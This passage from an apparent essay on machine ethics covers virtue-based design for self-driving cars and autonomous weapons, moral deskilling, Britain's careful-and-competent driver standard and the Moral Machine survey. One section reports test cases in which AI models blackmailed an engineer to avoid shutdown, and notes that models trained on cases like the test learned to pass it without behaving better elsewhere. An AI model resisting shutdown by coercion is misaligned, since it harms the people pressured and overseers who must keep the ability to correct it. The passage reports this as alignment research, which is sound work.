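
The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. States will decide whether the instrument is binding only after the experts have drafted it, so the experts must write rules on human control without knowing whether any government will be legally bound by them.

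## Can a machine have virtues?

For Aristotle, doing the right thing isn't enough to make an act virtuous. A man who returns a lost wallet only because someone is watching does what an honest man would do, but he doesn't act honestly. Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, quote Aristotle's three conditions from the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The agent must act with knowledge, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and stable character.

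Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine such as an autonomous weapon could make the wise judgements that Aristotle expected of a responsible adult. The same question applies to a self-driving car that slows down outside a school at home time.

### Checking a car and a weapon

The car meets the first condition in a limited sense. Its software may label the figures at the kerb as children and predict that one of them might run out, but it does not understand why hitting a child would be terrible. Similarly, a weapon that holds its fire when a soldier raises his hands has detected a posture, but its software need not represent what it means to surrender.

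The second condition is harder to meet. The car slows down because its cost function or its training favours doing so. If engineers changed the weights, it would pass the school at full speed. The car has no reason of its own to keep slowing down, whereas an honest woman whose employer tells her to lie has her own reason to refuse.

Constantinescu and Crisp are more generous and think AI systems might meet both conditions now or soon. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI systems don't act for the right reasons. They say an AI system calculates from its training data, while a virtuous person's reasons have become part of how she sees a situation.

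They think AI fails the third condition, even though software doesn't get tired or tempted and a car will drive the same way until its next update. A stable character also has to show itself in different kinds of situation. If a driver slowed down for schools but drove past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, we would doubt that she cared about children's safety, unless she didn't know what the lights meant. Waymo's cars have a very good record with pedestrians, yet they did drive past such buses, in some cases after Waymo had tried to correct the fault. This suggests that their caution is a collection of separate skills, each of which can fail while the others work.

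Aristotle also expected a virtuous person to have the right feelings. Someone who tells the truth while longing to lie shows admirable self-control, but an honest person doesn't have to struggle. Constantinescu and Crisp set this requirement aside because AI systems have no feelings.

### Behaving as a virtuous person would

Constantinescu and Crisp distinguish a virtuous act, which is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances, from an act that someone does virtuously. Suppose a child is standing in the path of a vehicle. A passer-by could push her to safety, or a stone could roll down a hillside and knock her clear. They place a robot that pushes her somewhere between the two. It would be closer to the passer-by if it had a general instruction to protect children and had to work out what that required. They conclude that a machine can behave virtuously but can't be virtuous.

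*Virtues for AI* (Ohlhorst, 2025) draws on a different tradition, in which a virtue is any excellent disposition. Some philosophers require a virtue to come from good motives, while others require only that it reliably produces good results. Ohlhorst thinks today's AI systems can have virtues of the second sort, and compares them to the sharpness of a knife rather than the virtues of a knight. In this sense, a car is considerate if it reliably leaves cyclists enough room.

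Using the word this way changes Aristotle's theory by dropping its requirement about choice. A cyclist may not mind, since she is equally safe either way. But in people, motives help us predict what someone will do in a new situation. Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business, might well cheat a customer who could never find out, while a shopkeeper who cared about honesty wouldn't. If a car has no motives, its engineers need some other reason to expect it to behave well in situations they haven't tested.

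### Learning by practice

Supporters of virtue-based design think learning can provide that reason. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, point out that Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through habit, and that young people can't have practical wisdom because it requires experience of particular cases. They infer that a machine can't have practical wisdom either until it has learned from realistic data.

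They have in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. They suggest basing a moral reward on other people's reactions, the machine's review of its own past actions and the example of admirable people. Engineers would first build a system that could form dispositions, then place it somewhere it could learn the right ones. This might help in situations that nobody foresaw, where a purely rule-based system has no rule to apply.

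Berberich and Diepold acknowledge that the analogy depends on equating good performance of a task with virtuous action. Aristotle thought that habit also changes what a person enjoys and cares about. A child whose parents make her share her toys, for example, may come to like sharing. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, but somebody else chooses the reward.

Gibea and Uszkai (2026) apply the idea to ordinary traffic in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*. They accept that a car can't be virtuous, but propose giving it "functional" practical wisdom, which means training it to drive as a wise local driver would.

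One of their examples is a road in Bucharest that widens from three lanes to four, with the third and fourth for turning right. At rush hour some drivers queue in the third lane, while others drive past in the second and cut across into the fourth. Drivers in the queue sometimes regard them as cheats and block them. But no rule sets who has priority, and the manoeuvre may use the road more efficiently. A wise driver would see this and let them in. The authorities eventually put up a barrier that gave cars from the second lane free access to the fourth.

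At another junction, drivers who are going straight cross a painted traffic island. This frees a lane for other cars and, according to Gibea and Uszkai, endangers nobody. A car that always obeyed the road markings would hold up other drivers.

One proposal is to have people label recordings of wise driving in each city and train cars on the results. Its proponents know that a common habit isn't necessarily a good one, and want pedestrians and cyclists to have a say. They haven't tested the proposal, and one of their own examples exposes a weakness. Drivers in Bucharest have to react fast, but Thessaloniki has many more mopeds and scooters. A wise driver from Bucharest would notice this on her first visit and drive more gently, but a car trained in Bucharest would need a new module trained on recordings from Thessaloniki, because it would have copied her habits without her ability to adjust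 them.

### Courage as a number

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) simulates software agents that learn virtues. In a tragedy of the commons, each individual does better by acting selfishly, but everyone suffers if they all do. In the simulation, 100 agents live on an island without food. Every day they cross a bridge to one of four other islands, only one of which has food at any time. On each crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, and it drowns unless another agent rescues it. Agents can also ask each other where the food is and beg for a share.

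Each agent has three virtues, courage, generosity and honesty, each represented by a number between −1 and +1. An agent shares food if its generosity is above 0 and tells the truth about the food if its honesty is above 0. It attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, s, which also varies between −1 and +1. The attempt succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2, and if it fails, both agents drown.

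If nobody else would have helped, a successful rescue saves one life and a failed one costs the rescuer's. The average number of lives saved per attempt is therefore

(1 − s)/2 − (1 + s)/2 = −s.

So a rescue is worth attempting only if s is below 0, which is exactly when an agent with a courage of 0 attempts it. An agent with a courage of 0.5 also attempts a rescue when s is 0.4, and 100 such attempts would save 30 agents and drown 70 rescuers. Aristotle's mean between cowardice and recklessness is therefore a courage of 0, which is also the value a utilitarian would choose.

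The agents started with random virtues. After each response to another agent, the program checked whether the action had raised or lowered the agent's score and adjusted the relevant virtue accordingly. Stenseke calls the score a measure of eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for living well, and tried three versions of it. In some runs, agents could also learn from exemplars. An agent met another at random and copied its virtues if the two had the same kind of score and the other's was higher. When an agent died, a new one replaced it, usually with the average of two other agents' virtues.

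Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 simulated days. These are the average death rates on the scale he used, where lower is better:

| What raises an agent's score | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | not run |
| Serving its own interests | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Gaining praise and avoiding blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| A mix of selfish and selfless aims | 1.84 | 1.80 |

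With the mixed score and exemplars, the death rate was 26% lower than without learning. Praise and blame helped much less, and the 10% improvement might be chance, because the runs without learning varied a lot. Stenseke's explanation is that the agents taught each other to be reckless by praising every rescue attempt and every gift. Exemplars made things much worse among selfish agents, because they copied the most successfully selfish ones.

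A car that learned from human drivers could have the same problem. In 2019 Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and two colleagues published a formal account of learning from exemplars, which Stenseke summarises. One agent admires another's action if it has a desired consequence and so causes a pleasant emotion. If this happens repeatedly, the admired agent becomes an exemplar, and the admirer learns to perform the same type of action in the same situation. The researchers call their account "embryonic". Without a better test of what deserves admiration, a learner might pick as its exemplar a driver who speeds, always arrives early and hasn't yet had a crash.

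Some critics would say that Stenseke's agents are really utilitarian, since they learn from outcomes. Stenseke answers that outcomes guide the learning but the agent's character produces the action. That is a fair description of the program, but he also judges the agents by their death rate, which he admits is a crude utilitarian measure. Ohlhorst objects that the programmer decides what counts as flourishing for an agent, whereas for Aristotle this depends on the agent's own nature.

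The simulation is also very far from real driving or targeting. Its agents receive the exact strength of the current, and each situation calls for only one virtue, which the program has picked in advance. On a road, picking the right virtue is often the hard part. A generous driver may stop and wave a pedestrian across into the path of a car in the next lane because she lacks the practical wisdom to see that this isn't the moment for generosity. Stenseke acknowledges that his agents never face a conflict between virtues.

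### Weapons with moral habits

In his essay *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, adapted from a 2022 article, the philosopher Don Howard defends virtue-based design for weapons. He starts from Arkin's argument that machines could commit fewer war crimes than soldiers, but concedes that nobody can write a rule for every battlefield situation. He would therefore keep Arkin's programmed rules and add a system that learns habits of moral response, much as children do.

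Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores a warning sign. The driver may be a suicide bomber, or he may be taking his wife to hospital and have missed the sign. The rules of engagement might permit a guard to fire, but an experienced guard might notice that the driver is sounding his horn and waving a cloth out of the window. Howard hopes a weapon could learn to respond to such details.

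Arkin himself objects that if the weapon learned, it couldn't justify its choices and its operator couldn't reliably predict them. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they make up reasons when asked to justify a moral choice. Even if that is true, armies have long experience of how soldiers go wrong, and soldiers don't all share one learned flaw, as copies of a weapon would.

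Some critics object that people disagree about morality. Howard replies that most states have at least accepted the laws of war. Those laws give engineers a standard to train towards, but not a method for recognising a frightened husband.

Howard also wants governments to test these weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check that a new weapon would comply with international law. Manufacturers would have to show that the weapon performed reliably in realistic trials, but they wouldn't have to reveal their software. The tests would depend on the weapon's task. The British Brimstone missile, for example, has a mode in which it finds its own targets within a set area, and Howard says it only needs to distinguish types of vehicle, such as tanks and passenger cars. An autonomous sentry at a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions.

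This approach is sensible for Brimstone, but a missile that only has to recognise tanks hardly needs moral habits. The sentry needs them because it will face situations too varied for rules to cover. It would therefore gain the most from learning, but no set of trials could cover those situations either, so trials are least informative about the sentry.

There is little evidence yet that anyone could build such a weapon. Howard and Ioan Muntean, who developed the underlying idea together, proposed evolving populations of neural networks until some had suitable virtues. Stenseke says that crucial details are missing and that the search would be practically infeasible. Howard and Muntean published a fragmentary experiment in which networks learned to spot anomalies in moral data.

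### Would it be wrong to build one?

Ryan Tonkens had argued that building a Kantian machine would conflict with Kant's ethics. In *Out of Character* (2012), he argues that creating virtuous autonomous machines would also violate some of the central principles of virtue ethics, and that a virtue ethicist therefore shouldn't create them.

One of Tonkens's worries is about consent. If a machine were a moral agent, it would be more than a tool, and people would have to consider whether it could flourish. But its makers would have chosen its purpose and might have made it unable to refuse. It is hard to see how a just person could create a moral agent and send it to war on those terms. Tonkens also doubts that combat robots could be courageous, and notes that they might leave human soldiers with fewer chances to show courage.

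The argument applies only to machines that are genuine moral agents. A car that reliably gives cyclists enough room has no will for its makers to override. Tonkens accepts that virtue ethics may help engineers make near-term systems more sensitive to ethical considerations. So his objection would count against any engineer who succeeded in meeting Aristotle's conditions, but not against Gibea and Uszkai's cars, or against Howard's weapons if all they have is trained habits.

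### Too little guidance, too little proof

A more practical complaint is that engineers can't tell from virtue ethics what to build. A standard reply, from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, is that each virtue and vice supplies a rule, such as "do what is just" or "do not do what is dishonest". But a rule like "be considerate to cyclists" doesn't specify how many seconds a car should wait behind one.

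Other theories have gaps too. Utilitarians have to decide how bad a broken leg is compared with a death, and Ross didn't say how much weight each of his duties should have. But once utilitarians have decided how bad each harm is, they can use accident data to settle much of the rest. Virtue ethicists have to ask what a wise driver would do, and sensible people disagree about who the wise drivers are.

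The problem is worst in a crash, when decisions must be fastest and engineers would have few examples of wisdom to copy. A good driver shows patience and anticipation in how she approaches a junction, and engineers can record that. But when a pedestrian steps out a second ahead of her, she reacts by reflex, and whether she swerves or brakes may have nothing to do with her character.

Verifying that a machine has a virtue is also difficult. Akrout and Steinbauer (2020), in *Machine Ethics*, point out that nobody can observe intentions, and that people often can't explain their own. They propose a system that generates an explanation for each decision and then trains on those explanations, so that they help shape later decisions. A self-driving car could give its explanation to the police or an insurer after a crash. Licensing officials could also show the car the same image in different contexts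 and check whether its decision changed in the right way.

Akrout and Steinbauer describe a framework and report no experiment. The explanations may also be misleading, since a system can learn to give explanations that satisfy an examiner but don't describe why the car steered as it did. Varying the context is a better test because it doesn't rely on what the system reports. If a car slows down for a child holding a ball but not for the same child holding a phone, engineers learn that its caution depends on what the child is holding, whatever explanation the system gives. But they can only test differences they have thought of.

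### Does trained character carry over?

Language models provide the best recent evidence on whether good behaviour extends to untested situations. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by trying to give them a certain character. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

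*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked much better, reducing its misbehaviour in the test to about zero, even though the model itself didn't face the dilemmas in training. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

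This is encouraging for supporters of virtue-based design. Drilling a model on particular cases resembles making a child recite "don't hit your sister", while practice in thinking through other people's problems is closer to what Aristotle meant by moral education. But the model that trained directly on cases like those in the test learned to pass it without behaving better elsewhere.

There is little evidence yet on whether the improvements last. An Anthropic study that used AI agents to correct alignment failures automatically didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A trait that disappeared when a model learned to write better software would fall well short of Aristotle's firm character. Anthropic also cautions that such tests are only proxies for real-world behaviour.

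The results apply to cars and weapons only indirectly. A language model is both trained and tested on text, so advice about one dilemma can affect its answer to another. A path planner turns sensor readings into steering and braking, so its makers can't train it on an essay about why cyclists deserve room unless they build it around a language model. Even then, they would have to show that the essay changes how the car steers as well as what the model writes.

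Engineers could test whether a car has learned consideration by training it to give cyclists plenty of room, leaving wheelchair users out of the training data, and then measuring how much room it gives someone using a wheelchair in the carriageway. If it passes too close, it has learned only something narrower about bicycles. Similarly, they could train a weapon to recognise surrender from raised hands and white flags, and then present it with a wounded soldier who can't lift his arms.

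## Whose virtues matter when a machine acts?

The people who design, test, launch and supervise a machine can have virtues, whether or not the machine can. Some philosophers therefore keep Aristotle's theory as it is and apply it to those people. They ask what sort of character the work requires, and what happens to the character of people who no longer make the decisions themselves.

### Soldiers and drivers out of practice

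In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argues that soldiers learn to use force well only by repeatedly judging whom to attack and when to stop, at first guided by someone who already does it well. If machines take over those judgements, soldiers lose the practice, then the skill, and eventually the virtues that depend on it, such as compassion and honour. Vallor calls this moral deskilling.

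Vallor thinks the decline of moral skill would be a loss even if machines made better decisions. People regret the disappearance of a craft even when factories make equally good pots, and she values moral skill far more than craft. But if an autonomous weapon would spare a hundred civilians a year, an army could hardly justify rejecting it to preserve its soldiers' moral skill. Vallor accepts that lower civilian casualties have to count.

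Her point about supervisors is more persuasive. Someone who can veto a weapon's attacks has to judge some of them better than the weapon does, and people learn to do that only by making such decisions themselves. If a supervisor receives requests to fire from 100 drones, one from each every ten minutes, she also has only six seconds per request. People tend to trust a computer's judgement over their own, so an unpractised supervisor may approve nearly everything.

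Vallor answers the objection that soldiers already make snap decisions by arguing that quick judgement can be good when it rests on years of practice. She concedes that armies could cause the same loss without machines, by training officers to follow decision trees.

Direct evidence of moral deskilling is hard to find. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) calls it a tangible threat and expects soldiers to slacken and gradually lose their military ethics, but this is a prediction. The best evidence concerns ordinary skills. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that airline pilots' rarely practised skills deteriorate, especially navigation and remembering procedures, while their ability to control the aircraft by hand held up better. Vallor has reason to worry if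 judging a target is more like navigating than like flying by hand.

In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 handed control back to the crew after an airspeed sensor failed, and the plane stalled and fell into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents this as a case of skill degradation. However, the accident report it quotes attributes the crash to a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, so the pilots may never have had the skill.

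The evidence about drivers is weaker. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) draws on interviews with 60 Australian drivers about features such as parking sensors and automatic braking. Some said they now struggled to park without a camera, but nobody tested them. Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* said they felt frightened or out of control when they drove an ordinary car. The IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports measurements of attention rather than skill. After a month with a Volvo that could steer itself in its lane, ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

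Lost driving skill matters most in cars that sometimes hand back control. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* points out that pilots may have several minutes to deal with a problem, while drivers have seconds, and that only pilots get retraining when their automation changes. A robotaxi passenger never has to take over. She loses some practice in patience and consideration, but she can get that elsewhere, such as when waiting in a queue, and people who never learned to drive aren't noticeably ruder than people who did. Soldiers can't practise deciding whether to kill someone in everyday life, so the argument about lost practice is much stronger for weapons.

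Automation can also be designed to teach. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a driving aid on 60 learners practising parking and racing in a simulator. The aid steered each learner towards situations where help made the most difference to her performance, then gave her less help in them. Learners who used it improved their unassisted driving up to seven times as much as those who used ordinary shared control, and had half as many collisions as those who practised alone. The experiment didn't test moral judgement, but Vallor suggests similar software for soldiers, which could point out morally important features of a battlefield or show a soldier how her past decisions compare with the standards of her profession.

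Vallor's preferred remedy is to use autonomous weapons only where people consistently make grave mistakes, and to leave other decisions to soldiers. Missile interceptors would probably qualify, since people react too slowly to do the job and shooting down missiles doesn't teach soldiers mercy.

### Can machines spare soldiers moral injury?

A soldier who fires at a car approaching a checkpoint and then finds a family inside may suffer for years, even if the rules allowed him to fire. This kind of lasting distress, which comes from having violated one's own moral standards, is called moral injury. *A Taste of Armageddon* (Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, 2022) treats it as a deterioration of character that just societies must try to prevent, and asks whether armies are therefore obliged to replace soldiers with machines.

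*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an article on the Blog of the APA, argues that a state shouldn't expose its troops to unnecessary moral, psychological or lethal risk, and that no other feasible policy would reduce those risks as much as developing autonomous weapons. The argument covers only weapons that follow the laws of war at least as well as the average drone under human control.

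Experience with drones gives some reason to doubt that distance protects people. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* quotes someone who felt no fear but had "a soul-crushing experience", and argues that operators far from danger may be deeply engaged in what they do. Nobody picks an autonomous weapon's individual targets, which might make the killing easier to bear but might also leave a supervisor feeling guilty about deaths she didn't choose. *Conscientious Centaurs* calls a soldier's involvement in what a human-machine team does "moral enmeshment". If ten supervisors replace 1,000 soldiers who would each have killed one person, far fewer people are exposed to moral injury, but each supervisor is involved in 100 deaths.

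It would also be hard to tell whether the policy had worked. Supervisors might report little distress because they had done nothing they thought wrong, or because they had stopped caring. The sociopath Purves and his colleagues imagined would never suffer moral injury. If moral injury is bad because it damages character, an army that prevents it by making people callous has made things worse.

The opposing claim, that courage, mercy and restraint need a person on the spot, is unconvincing for courage. Nobody lets a building burn so that firefighters can be brave, and an army that sends a robot to clear a minefield has no reason to regret that no soldier had to be brave. Mercy is different because it benefits the enemy. The enemy soldier Orwell described survived because Orwell saw him holding up his trousers and decided not to shoot.

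That person doesn't have to be physically close. A drone operator who saw the man on a screen could spare him too, as long as she had time to decide and was free to refuse. But anyone who can show mercy can also kill someone and regret it, so an army can't fully protect its soldiers from moral injury without giving up their mercy. The conflict is much smaller if autonomous weapons attack only objects such as missiles, and people still decide whether to attack human targets.

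### Releasing software with a known fault

Vallor doubts that armies could make up for soldiers' lost skill by training the engineers instead. Engineers don't practise using force, textbooks can't replace practice, and she thinks war games lack the moral seriousness of real practice. But engineers repeatedly make moral decisions of their own, such as whether to report an odd test result and when software is ready for release.

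Suppose a robotaxi company has an update that would prevent four injuries a month. Shortly before release, a test engineer finds that the new software sometimes fails to recognise a worker crouching beside an open manhole. She expects this to injure one worker every two months, which is how long a repair would take. The company's release checklist requires that an update reduce total injuries, that each known fault be below a set limit and that a manager sign. The update meets all three requirements, so the company can release it.

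An honest manager would first ask where the estimate came from. If the software missed the worker in 3 of 60 simulated encounters, the failure rate is 5%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. So the fault might injure nearly three workers in two months. A fair manager would notice that road workers bear all of the added danger, while most of the benefit goes to other people. And a manager with practical wisdom would look for an option that the checklist doesn't mention, such as switching off the new feature near registered road works. Suppose those streets account for 5% of the benefit and four fifths of the danger:

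| Decision | Injuries prevented in two months | Workers injured | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release everywhere | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Release, but switch the feature off near registered road works | 7.6 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

A utilitarian would also choose the third option once someone had thought of it. The manager should also warn the workers' employers, because 0.2 is still more than zero.

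Fixing a fault in a self-driving car or autonomous weapon depends on a test engineer reporting it, perhaps after her boss has promised a release date. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger because cold weather might stiffen the rubber seals. Managers had come to accept damage to the seals because it hadn't caused a disaster on earlier flights. A senior executive told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its advice, NASA launched the shuttle, and all seven astronauts died. NASA formally reviewed every launch beforehand, but the review depended on people being willing to act on bad news.

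A better checklist, with a line about restricted releases and another about uncertain estimates, would help the company. Good checklists record what wise people learned from earlier cases and remind tired people of what they would otherwise forget. But someone still has to answer the questions honestly and notice problems that aren't on the list yet. Even honest managers would need a limit from a regulator or one of the other theories to decide how rare a fault must be before release is acceptable.

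One brave engineer also can't do much in a company that pays bonuses for meeting release dates. Regulators have therefore begun to look at companies as well as their products. A new United Nations regulation, which the British government expected to take effect in early 2027, covers vehicles' features and their manufacturers' safety processes and culture.

Commanders face similar decisions. If a weapon misidentified a tractor as a tank in training, its commander should report the error even if the army might then withdraw the weapon. She may also have to postpone an attack that her superiors want. She needs enough experience of judging targets to recognise when the weapon is likely to be wrong, and automation may have deprived her of that experience.

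### The careful and competent driver

Britain has made an imagined good driver the legal standard for self-driving cars. Its courts already judge human drivers against a "careful and competent" driver. Driving below that standard counts as careless, and driving far below it counts as dangerous. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall.

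UK ministers asked for evidence in the summer of 2025 and published draft safety principles in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that cars must match careful and competent drivers but need not exceed them. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and being considerate towards cyclists, children and others. A car would also have to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS.

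Like virtue ethics, the standard refers to a kind of person rather than a number or a complete set of rules. In workshops held in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 members of the public described that person in terms of character, using words such as considerate, patient and calm. Some drivers in Leicester said that a driver can be too careful, and that a competent one knows how careful to be, which is close to Aristotle's idea of a mean between two faults.

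For Aristotle, virtue depends partly on motives, but a driver can meet the legal standard whatever their motives. A driver who slows down outside a school only because there is a speed camera still meets it, and so can a machine. The law also sets a minimum for everyone who drives, whereas a virtue is a form of excellence. The legal standard is therefore a standard of conduct for a role, and it takes from virtue ethics the method of comparing people with a good example.

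That method needs some agreement about who the good example is. One person in Stirling thought half of human drivers were careful and competent, while others thought the term should mean only the top 5%. The share of participants who found the standard reasonable rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, but people accepted it only once they understood that it was set above the average driver. The Dutch vehicle authority gives a more definite example, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

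Engineers have tried to make the idea testable. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving well in critical situations. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) argues that simulated tests focus too much on avoiding collisions, and proposes a framework for assessing driving behaviour as a whole. This would help to identify cars that are safe but too timid. In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* reported evidence that hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres were causing risk.

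### Where the comparison fails

The standard can be too lenient where machines are better than people. Courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond, according to the Department for Transport's summary of the 2025 evidence. At 50 km/h, a self-driving car that responded in a fifth of a second would start braking about 19 metres sooner. A car that took 1.6 seconds might match a careful human, but its makers would need to justify the delay if they could have made it faster.

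Many people want self-driving cars to be safer than a careful and competent driver. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a survey in which 37% would use a car as safe as such a driver, and about three quarters would use one that was much safer. The Department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one could delay cars that would save lives. It also rejects a numerical target for now, because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets it.

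Machines also make mistakes that careful people wouldn't. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) points out that a person who passes a driving test has shown only basic skills in normal traffic. Examiners can still assume a great deal about her, such as that she will recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child, but they can't assume this about software. Some respondents to the British consultation warned that self-driving cars might be "consistently wrong" in certain situations, or fail to recognise that they hadn't understood what was happening. The Department expects cars that behave carefully in tests to make the roads safer, but this depends on how well the tests cover such situations.

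Self-driving cars can also achieve good results without always behaving well. Waymo's cars met the Act's aim of safer roads in American conditions, but they sometimes passed stopped school buses, which a careful driver wouldn't do.

For a fault like this, it makes more sense to compare the company with a careful and competent manufacturer, which would tell the regulator promptly, check that the correction had worked, and keep its cars away from school bus routes if it hadn't. The draft principles don't cover a company's willingness to learn from incidents or cooperate with investigators. The Department left these to other parts of the regulatory system, such as conditions on a car's authorisation.

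## Can machines learn right choices from people's answers?

Britain's "careful and competent driver" standard depends partly on what people consider good driving. Some researchers would go further and use people's judgements in place of a moral theory. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, but millions of people can say which of two crashes seems worse, and a computer can learn from their answers.

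Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed doing this in four steps:

1. Ask each person to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as killing two passengers or three pedestrians.
2. Work out from the answers how much weight each person gives to features such as the victims' number and age.
3. Average everyone's weights.
4. In an emergency, score the possible outcomes with the average weights and pick the one that people would find least bad.

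The car would do this only if it couldn't avoid the crash and the law didn't settle the matter.

In the second step, a person's weights give each outcome a score, and the probability that she prefers outcome X to outcome Z is

Φ(score of X − score of Z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

Noothigattu and colleagues call the result a vote, but it depends on the average strength of people's preferences, so one person who answers consistently can outweigh two who waver. Suppose two people favour X over Z by 0.2, so each would choose X 58% of the time, and a third favours Z by 1. The average difference is (0.2 + 0.2 − 1)/3 = −0.2, so the car chooses Z even though two of the three people lean towards X.

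The researchers built the system from 18 million answers by 1.3 million people. With two outcomes to choose from, a model that averaged everyone's weights picked the same one as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. Averaging therefore loses little information, but this result doesn't show whether the choices were right. The individual models may also be inaccurate, because each person gave only about 14 answers. In a test with simulated voters, the system identified the correct winner only 84% of the time, even with 30 answers per voter.

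### The Moral Machine

The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website that a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors saw cartoons of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session had 13 choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

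They measured each preference by the gap between two groups' chances of being spared. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the results:

| More often spared | Less often spared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
| Larger group | Smaller group | 0.51 |
| Young people | Old people | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally | Jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of high social status | People of low social status | 0.35 |
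| Fit people | Unfit people | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| Those spared if the car stays on course | Those spared if it swerves | 0.06 |

A gap of 0.49 means visitors spared the young about three times in four. This preference conflicts with the German commission's ban on using personal features. Awad and colleagues don't think governments have to follow the public, but they expect a backlash when a car that gives children no priority kills children.

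The team also compared 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly.

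If carmakers followed each country's answers, a car would give children less priority in Japan than in Colombia. *The Relativistic Car* explains that these differing beliefs make different choices right only if moral relativism is true, the view that what is right depends on what a society believes. On the opposite view, at least one of the two countries is mistaken.

A follow-up study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The same pattern of preferences appeared in every country, though its strength varied.

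### Forced choices

The website offered only two options, so visitors couldn't refuse to choose by age or sex. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added a third option, treating both groups equally. With two options, 96.1% of their respondents preferred to save children over elderly people. With three, 22.2% did, and 77.3% chose equal treatment.

Part of that drop came from the wording. Equal treatment was the only option that didn't mention killing, so some people may have thought nobody would die if they chose it. When Bigman and Gray reworded it, 38.8% chose to save the children and 61.1% chose equal treatment. Far more people, 81.6%, still chose to save more lives.

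The Moral Machine team replied that more than half a million visitors had been able to correct their results with sliders, and that the strong preferences remained, including the one for the young. But Paulo and colleagues point out that people may not like to contradict choices they have just made. They also note that "equal treatment" is ambiguous. It could mean ignoring people's ages and staying on course, or tossing a coin. A coin toss between one person and five would kill the five half the time, and almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's study wanted to save the smaller group.

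Answers also depend on whose perspective respondents take. In an experiment reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who took the passenger's perspective were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people who took the pedestrian's were the most willing. The Moral Machine's visitors were self-selected, and they knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, but a car does not have that information.

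### Can a survey supply a moral premise?

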